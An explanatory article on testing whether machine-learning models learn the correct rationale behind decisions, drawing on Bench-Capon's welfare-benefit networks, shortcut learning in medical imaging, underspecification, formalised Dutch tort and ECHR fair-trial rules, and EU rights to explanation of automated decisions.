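# Testing and training the rationale behind a model's decisions

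## What a rationale is and why a correct decision is not enough

The rationale of a decision is the rule, or the structure of reasons, that can justify it. A decision can be correct even when the rule behind it is wrong. This is a practical problem in machine learning, because a program that learns from past decisions is given the decisions without the reasons for them, and it may learn a different pattern that gives the same answers nearly every time. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have studied the problem since 1993, mostly in small legal domains where they know the correct rule exactly and can compare it with what a program has learned. The problem takes a new form in large language models, which can state reasons for an answer that may or may not be what produced it.

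### A benefit with six conditions

The early work centres on a fictional welfare benefit, invented in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993), that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. ("Open texture" is the vagueness of legal terms whose limits nobody has fixed in advance.) Inventing a law instead of borrowing a real one made sense because nobody can judge the rule a program has learned from cases in a domain that nobody fully understands.

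An applicant must meet all six conditions. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern tools and wrote the conditions in logic, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | The applicant has reached pensionable age: 60 for a woman, 65 for a man | (Gender = female ∧ Age ≥ 60) ∨ (Gender = male ∧ Age ≥ 65) |
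| C₂ | The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years | At least 4 of Con₁, …, Con₅ are true |
| C₃ | The applicant is the patient's spouse | Spouse |
| C₄ | The applicant is not absent from the UK | ¬Absent |
| C₅ | The applicant has capital of no more than £3,000 | ¬(Resources ≥ 3000) |
| C₆ | The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away for an out-patient | (Type = in ∧ Distance < 50) ∨ (Type = out ∧ Distance ≥ 50) |

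The whole rule is then:

Eligible ⟺ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ C₄ ∧ C₅ ∧ C₆

The two columns disagree only about an applicant with exactly £3,000, who qualifies under the wording but not under the formula. People make this kind of mistake when they translate legal text into logic.

The conditions are deliberately of different kinds. Marriage and presence in the UK are yes-or-no matters, and capital has a simple threshold. The contribution condition combines five facts, none of which is indispensable. Age and distance are harder because the meaning of one fact depends on another. Sex matters only for applicants between 60 and 65, and a long journey disqualifies the wife of an in-patient but qualifies the wife of an out-patient.

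For example, a woman of 62 has paid her contributions in every one of the five years except the third. She lives in the UK, has £1,800 in savings, and is married to an in-patient at a hospital 30 miles away. The office should pay her, because she meets all six conditions. She is over 60, so C₁ holds, and four contributions are enough for C₂. She is the patient's spouse, she is not abroad, her savings are under the limit, and 30 miles is near enough for an in-patient. A man of 62 with the same file would get nothing, because he is three years too young. The woman would also get nothing if her husband were an out-patient, since 30 miles would then be too near. In each refusal, only one condition fails and the other five hold.

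### Learning from decided cases

A person can apply the six conditions because someone wrote them down. Bench-Capon wanted to know whether a neural network could learn them from decided cases alone.

A neural network is in effect a large formula with many adjustable numbers. Its nodes are arranged in layers, starting with an input layer that holds the facts of a case as numbers. Each node in the next layer combines the numbers that reach it, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. After one or more of these "hidden" layers, a single output node produces a number between 0 and 1. In the benefit example, 1 means "entitled" and 0 means "not entitled".

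Training sets the weights. A *training example is* one case together with its *label*, the correct decision for that case. The training program feeds in the facts, compares the network's output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly if the two differ. It repeats this until the outputs are close enough to the labels. Nobody gives the network the rule. Bench-Capon's training sets held 2,400 invented applicants, each with 64 facts. Twelve of those facts appear in the conditions, and the other 52 have no bearing on the outcome.

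A network could memorise its training examples, so researchers judge it on a *held-out test set* of labelled cases that were not used in training. *Accuracy* is the share of those cases the network decides correctly. An accuracy figure means little without the *base rate*, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. When half the applicants qualify, the base rate is 50 per cent, but it can be far higher. Steging and colleagues also built a model of the Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts. The model allows 1,024 possible cases, and in 912 of them nobody owes anything. A program that always answered "no duty to pay" would be right 89 per cent of the time without applying any of the law.

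Held-out cases guard against memorising, but they usually come from the same source as the training cases. Bench-Capon produced both sets with one program and changed only the random numbers. Any quirk in how the program generated applicants therefore appeared in both sets, and a network that learned the quirk instead of the law would still score well.

### The rule, the model and the explanation

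People can mean three different things by "the rule" when they discuss such a network, and they often slip from one to another when arguing about machine decisions.

- The *reference rule* is the rule that correct decisions should follow. Here it is the table of six conditions, and it would be the same if no network existed.
- The *rule the model computes* is whatever the trained network in fact does with every possible applicant. The weights settle it completely, even if nobody can put it into words.
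- The *explanation* is an account that somebody gives of the model's decision, such as a letter to the applicant, a chart that scores each input, or a paragraph in which a language model describes its own reasoning.

Suppose age has no effect on a network's output, which was very nearly true of two of the three networks Bench-Capon first trained. The network grants the benefit to the 62-year-old woman, and the office writes to her that she qualifies because she meets all six conditions, including being of pensionable age.

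The word "sound" means something different for each pair. A model is sound relative to the reference rule if the two agree on every condition. This network fails on C₁. Its decision about the woman is correct, but it would decide the same way if she were 30. An explanation is sound relative to the model if it reflects what actually produced the decision, a property called *faithfulness*. The letter is not faithful, because age played no part in the decision. A letter stating that age played no part would be faithful, and it would also reveal the network's fault. The letter is sound relative to the reference rule, because it states the law correctly and the woman is entitled to the money, but it gives no information about how the network will treat the next applicant.

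When people conclude from a persuasive justification that the model is reasoning properly, they are usually relying on this last comparison, which does not involve the model.

Accuracy is a coarse way to compare the network with the reference rule. Let r(x) be the rule's decision on case x, and f(x) the network's. Accuracy is the share of test cases where f(x) = r(x), so it depends on which cases the test set contains and doesn't measure each condition separately. The two functions can agree on 99 per cent of a sample and still disagree on every applicant who is too young but otherwise qualifies, if such applicants are rare in the sample. A test of soundness keeps five conditions satisfied, varies the facts behind the sixth, and checks whether f changes exactly where r does.

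### What an unsound rationale costs

The most direct problem with a faulty rationale is that the model can fail when the cases change. Steging and colleagues trained networks on 2,400 applicants, in which the ineligible ones often broke several conditions at once. On new applicants of the same sort, networks with one hidden layer were right 98.97 per cent of the time, averaged over 50 repetitions. When each ineligible applicant broke exactly one condition, the same networks were right 72.39 per cent of the time. The law was the same in both tests, and only the mix of applicants differed. The second mix is plausible. Bench-Capon pointed out that people with no chance of a benefit seldom claim it, so real refusals may well depend on one or two conditions, though the paper treats this argument as inconclusive.

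The second harm is to the person who receives the decision. The dispute behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice, began when an Austrian mobile telephone operator refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy, but the information the company gave her about the assessment, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information was false. Because the explanation did not match the refusal, she had nothing definite to argue against.

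European law now addresses her situation in two places. The first is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to contest many decisions based solely on automated processing and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this amounts to a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. It adds that a company claiming trade secrets must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. The second is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects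 that an organisation takes on the basis of output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. People harmed by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law does not already give them that right. The amendments of July 2026 kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but moved the requirements for Annex III systems, which include credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). In a dispute over automated telephone bills, a Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice what Article 86 requires, as EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) shows.

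The words "actually applied" make the GDPR right a right to a faithful explanation. A company can satisfy it by accurately describing the rule it used, even if the rule is bad. Soundness matters at the next step, when the person argues that the rule is wrong, which they can't do without a faithful explanation. The Court's suggestion about different data shows how demanding this requirement is. Suppose the benefits office tells a 62-year-old man whose claim it refused that he would have qualified at 65. That may be correct under the law, but it is false as an explanation of the decision if age has no effect in the network that made it. The office can find this out only by examining the network.

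Knowing a model's rationale also helps to repair it. Suppose the benefits office discovers it has paid a man of 40. If it knows only that the decision was wrong, it can recover the money but can't tell which other payments were wrong. Knowing that the network gives no weight to age would let the office predict those errors and choose training examples that make age matter. Steging and colleagues found that this kind of retraining works, at least in part. When they used training sets in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, accuracy on special tests of the age and distance conditions rose by roughly 30 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy was already close to 99% before the retraining, so it could not have shown that the network needed repair.

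### Where a correct answer may be enough

Bench-Capon himself grants that a model doesn't always need a sound rationale. He says that a correct answer is justification enough in image and speech recognition, and that the rationale was "interesting, but not critical" in the fields where neural networks had succeeded when he wrote, including character recognition. Part of the difference between these tasks and legal decisions is in the inputs. The dots in a scanned letter are all of one kind and contribute to the answer in much the same way, whereas the facts in a legal case are of many kinds, and one fact can cancel or reverse the effect of another.

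Another difference, which probably matters more, is that we can check how a machine read a handwritten digit without knowing its reasons. Nobody has written down the reference rule for a handwritten 7, and nobody needs one. If a sorting machine reads a postcode correctly, the letter arrives, and the recipient has no use for the machine's reasons. Anyone who doubts the reading can look at the envelope. With the benefit, the only way to find out whether the office should have paid is to go through the six conditions, so finding the right answer requires finding the right reasons.

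Steging and colleagues object to the exemption even for vision. They cite experiments in which changing an image too slightly for a person to see radically altered a classifier's output. This is a real objection where someone has a motive to tamper, as with the amount on a cheque. It matters less for ordinary post, where next month's envelopes will look much like those in the test set and a misread one arrives a day late. The exemption for handwriting therefore seems right, but it depends on the circumstances of the task.

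Requiring a sound rationale also has a drawback. Much of the appeal of neural networks was that decided cases would be enough to train them, so nobody would need to understand the domain. But to judge a network's rationale, someone has to know what the rule should have been. Bench-Capon acknowledged that the work then starts to resemble the older method of building a rule-based system by hand, with its rounds of drafting, testing and refining.

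## How a model can score 99 per cent without learning the rule

In Bench-Capon's first experiment, half of the 2,400 training cases were applicants who met every condition. To make the other half, his program took each condition in turn, generated 200 applicants who failed it, and filled in their other facts at random. As a result, refused applicants usually failed several conditions. Steging and colleagues call this kind of data *type A*.

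Bench-Capon included 52 irrelevant facts in each file because someone who doesn't understand a domain would feed in everything available, and he wanted to know whether this did any harm. He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, and tested them on 2,000 new cases from the same program. They scored 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent. The base rate was about 50 per cent.

He then took applicants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women. A network that had learned the rule would have switched from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and at 65 for men. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, so they would have paid applicants of any age. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but it started paying far too early, and its thresholds for men and women were 15 years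 apart instead of five. In all three networks, the output stayed close to 1 however far away the hospital was, for both in-patients and out-patients.

### Why the missing conditions cost so little

An applicant who is too young for the benefit has probably also missed some contributions, or has too much money, or isn't married to the patient. A network can correctly refuse that person for any of these reasons without using age.

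Bench-Capon calculated how many of the 1,200 ineligible applicants a network would correctly refuse if it applied only some of the six conditions. A network that applies only the spouse condition refuses the 200 applicants whom the program made fail that condition. It also refuses about half of the other 1,000, because the program set at random whether they were spouses. The total is about 700. It rises to about 1,000 with two conditions, 1,125 with three and 1,175 with four.

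The general formula is short. Let the rule have n conditions, of which the network applies k. A refused applicant slips through only if two things are true: the program made that applicant fail one of the n − k conditions that the network leaves out, and the applicant happens to satisfy all k of the others. So

share of refusals missed = (n − k)/n × (1/2)ᵏ

With n = 6 and k = 4, this is 2/6 × 1/16 = 1/48, or 25 of the 1,200. The network makes no other errors, because treating a condition as satisfied never causes it to reject an eligible applicant. It gets 2,375 of 2,400 cases right, or 98.96 per cent.

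The same arithmetic suggests why the networks stopped learning where they did. Once a network applied four conditions, only about 25 of its 2,400 training cases still produced errors from which it could learn that age or distance mattered.

The formula assumes that the network applies its k conditions perfectly, that the conditions fail independently, and that each fails half the time when the program fills in the facts at random. The conditions are independent because no two share a fact. The figure of one half is only approximate. It is right for marriage, but applicants fail the contributions condition 81 per cent of the time, because only 6 of the 32 combinations of five random yes-or-no contributions have four or more yeses. Steging and colleagues put the average number of failed conditions per refused applicant in the 1993 data at 4.1, whereas the formula implies 3.5.

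A network that ignores some conditions can therefore score even higher on real type A data than the formula predicts. With the ranges of age, savings and distance that Steging and colleagues used, a network that left out age and distance but applied the other four conditions perfectly would miss only about six refusals and score about 99.8 per cent. If Bench-Capon's ranges were similar, the close match between 98.96 per cent and his actual scores is partly luck, and his networks made more mistakes than two missing conditions would explain.

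### One failure at a time

A different test confirms this. In *type B* data, every refused applicant fails exactly one condition, so a network must detect that condition to refuse the applicant correctly. Bench-Capon's networks scored 72.25, 76.67 and 74.33 per cent on this data.

The table gives the expected accuracy of a network that applies some of the six conditions perfectly and treats the rest as satisfied, when half the applicants are eligible.

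| Conditions applied | Refusals missed, type A (of 1,200) | Accuracy, type A | Accuracy, type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Leaving out two conditions should have lowered the networks' accuracy on type B data by about 17 points, but it fell by 23 to 28. If the network with one hidden layer, which scored 72.25 per cent, still approved everyone who was eligible, it must have wrongly approved about a third of the applicants who failed one of the four conditions it had supposedly learned.

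Bench-Capon doesn't say how many applicants in this test were eligible. If none were, the expected score would be 66.7 per cent and the networks would have beaten it. But half the applicants in the 2021 replication's type B sets were eligible, and the networks there scored only 71 to 73 per cent, so the shortfall seems real.

A likely reason is that type A training rarely includes cases where one condition decides the outcome. When most refused applicants fail about four conditions, a network can count each failure as a few points against the applicant and refuse when the total is high enough. A single failure may then be too little to trigger a refusal. With the ranges used in the replication, only about nine of the 1,200 refusals in a type A set fail exactly one condition, so a network that misjudged those applicants would lose very little accuracy.

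Bench-Capon wrote that the result "proves little", since it depends on how the failures are distributed and perhaps on the particular networks. The best evidence on whether models trained on real data have the same fault comes from medicine.

### Shortcuts

The benefit networks relied on parts of the real rule. A model can also rely on a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not part of the rule.

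Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to see what such models learn. The training data combined 408 images of infected patients, taken from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 images without the disease from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore predicted the diagnosis. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

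One such difference was the style of the small marker that shows left and right on an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues took one infected and one uninfected patient and swapped the markers on their X-rays. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by about a million and divided the odds for the infected patient by about 280. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. The models did seem to pick up some genuine signs in the lungs, but the researchers concluded that these accounted for only a minority of the performance.

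A shortcut can also be medically meaningful, which makes it harder to spot. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict gene mutations from microscope slides of bowel tumours. Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a genetic feature of some tumours that goes with a recognisable change in the tissue, so a model could use that change as a shortcut for predicting BRAF mutations. The model scored 0.78 for BRAF, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

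The researchers then sorted patients by whether they had the mutation, MSI, both or neither. The model's scores matched patients' actual mutation status when they had both or neither, but not when they had only one. This repeats the 1993 result in a hospital setting: two things usually occur together, the model responds mostly to one of them, and the errors appear only when one occurs without the other. Among patients without MSI, scores were still slightly higher for those with the mutation, so the model did not fail completely.

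Other researchers have found the same weakness in a study of more than 8,000 samples from four types of cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). The models' accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as MSI-positive tumours. On some tasks they scored just over 80 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent from the tumour grade that pathologists already record.

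### When many models tie

The X-ray data pushed every model towards the same mistake. Sometimes the data fit several rules equally well, and chance decides which one a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

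They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, however carefully the fitting is done, but the first leads to a peak of about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 15 per cent.

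Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this, so more combinations of those numbers can reach the same score. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary photographs kept out of training, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, two copies typically gave different answers for 16 per cent of the images.

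The copies can differ in their rationale as well as their robustness. In another experiment the researchers trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human judgements. The researchers then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or to one about a woman, and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was about 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others, a difference that could not be seen in their test scores.

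Bench-Capon's three networks show the same thing on a small scale. The one with the highest ordinary score ignored age and did worst on type B data, while the only one that responded to age had the lowest ordinary score. This doesn't show that weaker scores go with sounder rules, because the difference was ten cases in 2,000, and in the replication the networks with three hidden layers handled age no better than the others on average. The 1993 network's partial success with age was probably an accident of one training run.

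### Why more test cases of the same kind don't help

Testing on more cases from the same source makes the estimate of accuracy more precise, but the estimate still applies only to cases from that source. When the score is near 99 per cent, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points with 2,000 cases and almost zero with two million. A network that leaves out age and distance still scores about 99 per cent on type A data with either number of cases.

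More *training* data can help a little, because it contains more of the rare informative cases. When Steging and colleagues used 50,000 type A training cases instead of 2,400, accuracy on type B cases rose to between 81 and 83.5 per cent. Accuracy on type A cases was now 99.8 per cent, so the problem was even harder to detect with the ordinary test.

An examiner could still go through the errors on type A data one by one and notice that the people wrongly paid were too young or at the wrong distance. This works only because the data contain a few applicants for whom those conditions decide the outcome. In the American X-ray data, the source of an image fully determined its label, so a model could get every held-out case right by recognising the source, leaving no errors to examine.

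Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Mirage*. They took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The held-out questions had the same hidden patterns in their wording as the training questions.

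Asadi and colleagues also gave six widely used image and video tests to four large commercial models without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model used them. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from lucky guesses at multiple-choice questions, and a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it is provided.

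Testing on cases from a new source is a better check, as the Valencia images showed, but a shortcut can also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at unfamiliar hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both the old hospital and the new one, a model that partly diagnoses by sex will look sound at both.

Looking back on the 1993 paper, Verheij concluded that the patterns in a set of decisions do not determine the rules that produced them. A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes cases where they lead to different decisions.

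## Writing down the rule to test against

To find cases where a model and the correct rule disagree, a tester has to know the correct decision without asking the model, because a model always agrees with its own rule. The training data don't identify the correct rule either, since several rules can fit them almost equally well. The rule has to come from another source, such as a statute or people who know the field, and be exact enough for a program to apply it to any case the tester invents.

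Bench-Capon had this knowledge because he made up the benefit. With real law, someone has to extract the rule from texts written for lawyers, and their choices affect which decisions count as correct.

### The Dutch duty to repair damage

Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code govern when someone who causes damage must pay for it. In *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases*, Verheij (2017) broke the two articles down into arguments and exceptions. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues then wrote the articles as one formula with ten yes-or-no facts and five conditions.

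| | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | The act caused the damage | Cause |
| c₂ | The person is answerable for the act, through fault, by law or by common opinion | Fault ∨ Law ∨ Opinion |
| c₃ | The act was unlawful: it broke an unwritten rule of proper conduct, or it broke a statutory duty or violated a right without justification | Conduct ∨ (Statute ∧ ¬Justified) ∨ (Right ∧ ¬Justified) |
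| c₄ | Someone suffered damage | Damage |
| c₅ | If the act broke a statutory duty, the purpose of that duty is to prevent this kind of damage | ¬(Statute ∧ ¬Purpose) |

Duty to repair ⟺ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃ ∧ c₄ ∧ c₅

A driver who carelessly backs into a parked car and dents it has violated the owner's right, is at fault, and has caused damage. No statutory duty is involved, so all five conditions hold and the driver must pay. If a police officer had ordered the manoeuvre, the order could count as a justification, in which case c₃ would fail.

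The last condition, c₅, is an exception to the other four. Suppose an unlicensed dentist takes patients from a licensed one nearby. Working without a licence breaks a statutory duty, and the licensed dentist loses money as a result. But the licensing rules exist to protect patients, not competitors, so c₅ fails and the unlicensed dentist owes the licensed dentist no damages.

Breaking a statutory duty therefore affects two conditions in opposite ways. The other nine facts can combine in 512 ways. In 7 of them, adding a broken statutory duty creates a duty to pay, and in 35 it removes one. A tester who changes this fact to probe c₃ must also make sure that c₅ still holds. The welfare benefit is easier to test because no two of its conditions share a fact, so a tester can change one condition without affecting the rest.

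The 35 combinations also reveal a weakness in the formula. Suppose the driver who dented the parked car had also breached a statutory duty unrelated to the damage, such as paying road tax. Under the formula, this driver owes the owner nothing, although a driver who had paid the tax would have to pay for the repair. A court would hardly accept this, since violating the owner's right should be enough by itself. Verheij avoided the problem by assuming that an act is unlawful in only one of the three ways. Steging and colleagues' data include every combination of the ten facts, so they contain cases that this assumption excludes.

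Some choices in writing the formula are about how to interpret the law. Read literally, article 6:162 lets a justification excuse all three kinds of unlawful act. Dutch legal scholars often hold that a justification can't excuse a breach of proper conduct, because justified conduct isn't improper in the first place. Verheij takes this view, and the formula reflects it. The formula imposes a duty to pay in 112 cases, but under the literal reading there would be no such duty in 42 of them. A network that had learned the literal reading perfectly would therefore fail a test built from this formula.

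### The right to a fair trial

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and it has too many parts for a five-line table. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, wrote it down as an *abstract dialectical framework*. Such a framework has three components:

- a set S of statements, which are the nodes of a diagram;
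- a set L of links, which show which other statements (its "children") each statement depends on;
- an acceptance condition C_s for every statement s, which is a function that determines the status of s from the status of its children.

In the legal version, the nodes form a tree. The verdict, whether the state violated Article 6, is at the top. The law divides that question into *issues*, which form the next level. *Abstract factors*, the considerations that decide an issue, are below the issues, and *base-level factors*, the answers to yes-or-no questions about the case, are at the bottom. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, uses a version with 5 issues, 14 abstract factors and 32 base-level factors to train networks.

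Two of the issues are procedural: whether the applicant is the victim, and whether the complaint is admissible. The others are whether the trial was fair and public, whether the court presumed the applicant innocent, and whether the applicant had the minimum rights of defence. In Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2020), in *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes in European Court of Human Rights*, the condition for the verdict amounts to

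Violation ⟺ Victim ∧ Admissible ∧ ¬(Fair and public ∧ Presumed innocent ∧ Minimum rights)

In one branch of the lower levels, six questions determine whether the court handled publicity properly, which is one requirement of a fair and public trial. Four are about reasons for keeping the public out, such as safety, and two are about whether the hearing and the judgment were public. Both must have been public if there was no reason for privacy, and both must have been closed if there was one. A closed hearing can therefore count for or against the state, much as a long journey can count for or against an applicant for the welfare benefit.

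The researchers built the framework using a method called ANGELIC, which *ANGELIC II* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) describes in full. They took the issues from the Convention and the factors from guides to Article 6, then split each factor until they reached questions that a lawyer who knew the case could answer with confidence. This can take several rounds. Atkinson, Collenette and Bench-Capon found that only a specialist could answer the questions in an early tool, so an expert on the Convention added intermediate levels until the questions suited the intended users.

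The builders then check the framework against decided cases. Collenette and colleagues' framework reached the same verdict as the Court in 39 of 40 cases, and they traced the one error to a question about unreasonable delay that they had answered wrongly. This is good evidence that the framework can reproduce the Court's reasoning, but weaker evidence about how it would do on undecided cases, because the researchers answered its questions using judgments in which the Court had already explained its decision.

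A good score on 40 cases can also leave mistakes in the formulas. In the published table, the condition for being able to defend oneself in person has the form

Lawyer ∧ ((Waived ∧ ¬Escaped) ∨ ¬Escaped)

where the three facts are that nobody kept the applicant from seeing a lawyer, that the applicant waived the right, and that the applicant tried to escape trial. This simplifies to Lawyer ∧ ¬Escaped, so the waiver never makes any difference. A model that ignored waivers would pass every test derived from this formula, whatever the law requires.

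Steging and colleagues made a different mistake by labelling a case a "violation" when all five issues are true, which means the applicant had a fair trial. The mistake is harmless in their experiments, which test only whether networks learn the five issues, but it would be serious in a tool for real applicants.

### Rules that nobody can state completely

Both formulas end in questions that somebody has to answer, and some of these, such as whether a delay was unreasonable, require judgement. Bench-Capon and Visser make this point in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* about an early program for the British Nationality Act. The program's definitions were complete only because it left the user to resolve every vague term.

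The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 for what he called the "possibility of vagueness" in our concepts. In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied it to situations that a law's general wording does not settle and a court has to decide. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that the two described different things, because Waismann wrote about concepts in language and Hart about something closer to ordinary vagueness in law.

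Hart's version is more useful for testing. He distinguished "a core of settled meaning" from "a penumbra of debatable cases". Bench-Capon and Visser describe systems that make this distinction with two sets of conditions, one sufficient for a concept to apply and one sufficient for it not to apply. When a case meets neither set, the system gives no answer. A reference rule can take the same form, and a tester would then score the model only on cases where the rule gives an answer.

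The settled core also changes as courts change their minds. Collenette and colleagues cite other researchers' experiment with programs that predicted Article 6 outcomes from case texts. The programs were right 80 per cent of the time when the researchers ignored the cases' dates. They were right 64 per cent of the time on cases from 2014 and 2015 when trained on cases up to 2013, and 59 per cent of the time on cases from 2016 and 2017 when trained only on cases from before 2005. Smaller training sets may explain part of the fall, but a reference rule still needs a date, because a twenty-year-old verdict may be a poor guide to what a model should decide today. An abstract dialectical framework makes the rule easier to update, because each node depends only on its children and an editor can change one without editing the others.

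Experts can also disagree. In *Annotated insights into legal reasoning*, 27 final-year law students labelled 695 Article 6 cases with the elements of such a framework. Their mean majority agreement was above 95 per cent, which suggests people with some training can use these categories consistently. But the students were identifying reasons in cases the Court had already decided, and lawyers on opposite sides of a new case would probably agree less.

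### Testing with partial knowledge

A tester who can't write down the whole rule may still know some things that any correct rule must satisfy.

The simplest rule is that certain facts must not matter. If two cases x and x′ differ only in such a fact, the model must give them the same output, f(x) = f(x′). The applicant's name is an obvious example. Dates and places often shouldn't matter either, but according to *Annotated insights into legal reasoning*, explanations from models that predict human rights judgments often rely on them.

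Other facts may matter, but only in one direction. HYPO, an early program for reasoning about trade secrets, incorporated the principle that a company's claim gets weaker as more people learn the secret. Testing a model against this principle doesn't require knowing how much weaker. If x′ is the same case as x with fewer disclosures, a model f that scores the claim's strength must give f(x′) ≥ f(x). The test does require an expert who is sure the direction never reverses, so it would be a mistake to use it for broken statutory duties in Dutch law or for closed hearings under Article 6.

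Decided cases provide a third kind of knowledge. If a court found for one side, it should also find for that side in any case that is at least as strong, which lawyers call reasoning *a fortiori*. Let P be the factors that favoured the winner of the old case, and N the factors against. A new case with factors P′ and N′ must go the same way if

P′ ⊇ P and N′ ⊆ N

Collenette and colleagues discuss *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, in which an American court noted that information can be a trade secret even if competitors could easily duplicate it, provided its owner has kept it substantially secret. A later owner who took the same precautions with information that was harder to copy would have a stronger claim, as long as nothing else weakened it.

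Credit decisions show how these tests work together. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) lists five factors for granting a credit card and five against, and gives two past decisions. The bank refused an applicant whose only factor was a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and insufficient income, but also a long and stable employment history.

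Suppose a bank's model refuses a new applicant who has a limited credit history, a stable job and significant assets. The tester changes the applicant's name, and the output stays the same, as it should. The tester then adds a consistent record of repaying loans, and the model's score for the applicant falls. That is a fault, because a good repayment record should only help. The refusal is also a fault, because the new applicant has everything that favoured the approved applicant, plus assets, and only one of the two factors that counted against the approved applicant. The tester can establish all this without a complete theory of who deserves credit.

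The ten factors allow 1,024 combinations. The approval determines the answer for 64 of them and the refusal for 16, about 8 per cent in total. Neither decision determines the answer for someone with a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank, because the refused applicant had nothing in their favour and the approved one had a stable job, which this person lacks. The method that Fungwacharakorn and colleagues build on would produce a refusal here, because it ignores whether each factor favours approval or refusal. A tester should leave such an applicant out of the test.

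Partial tests are better at catching a bad rule than at confirming a good one. For example, a model that approves everybody passes every test of irrelevance and direction, and fails only on the past refusal. Yes-or-no factors also leave out differences of degree. If the new applicant earned far less than the approved one, both would count as having insufficient income, but the precedent would no longer clearly apply.

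### Reasons the experts missed

When a model fails such a test, its developer can reply that the experts' rule is incomplete and the model has found a valid reason they overlooked. Dutch tort law shows that this is possible. A printer named Lindenbaum lost business because one of its employees was giving information about its offers to a competitor, Cohen. Cohen was not liable under existing rights and statutory duties, but in 1919 the Dutch Supreme Court held Cohen liable for breaching proper social conduct. If a model had reached the same decision, a tester using a reference rule from 1918 would have marked it wrong.

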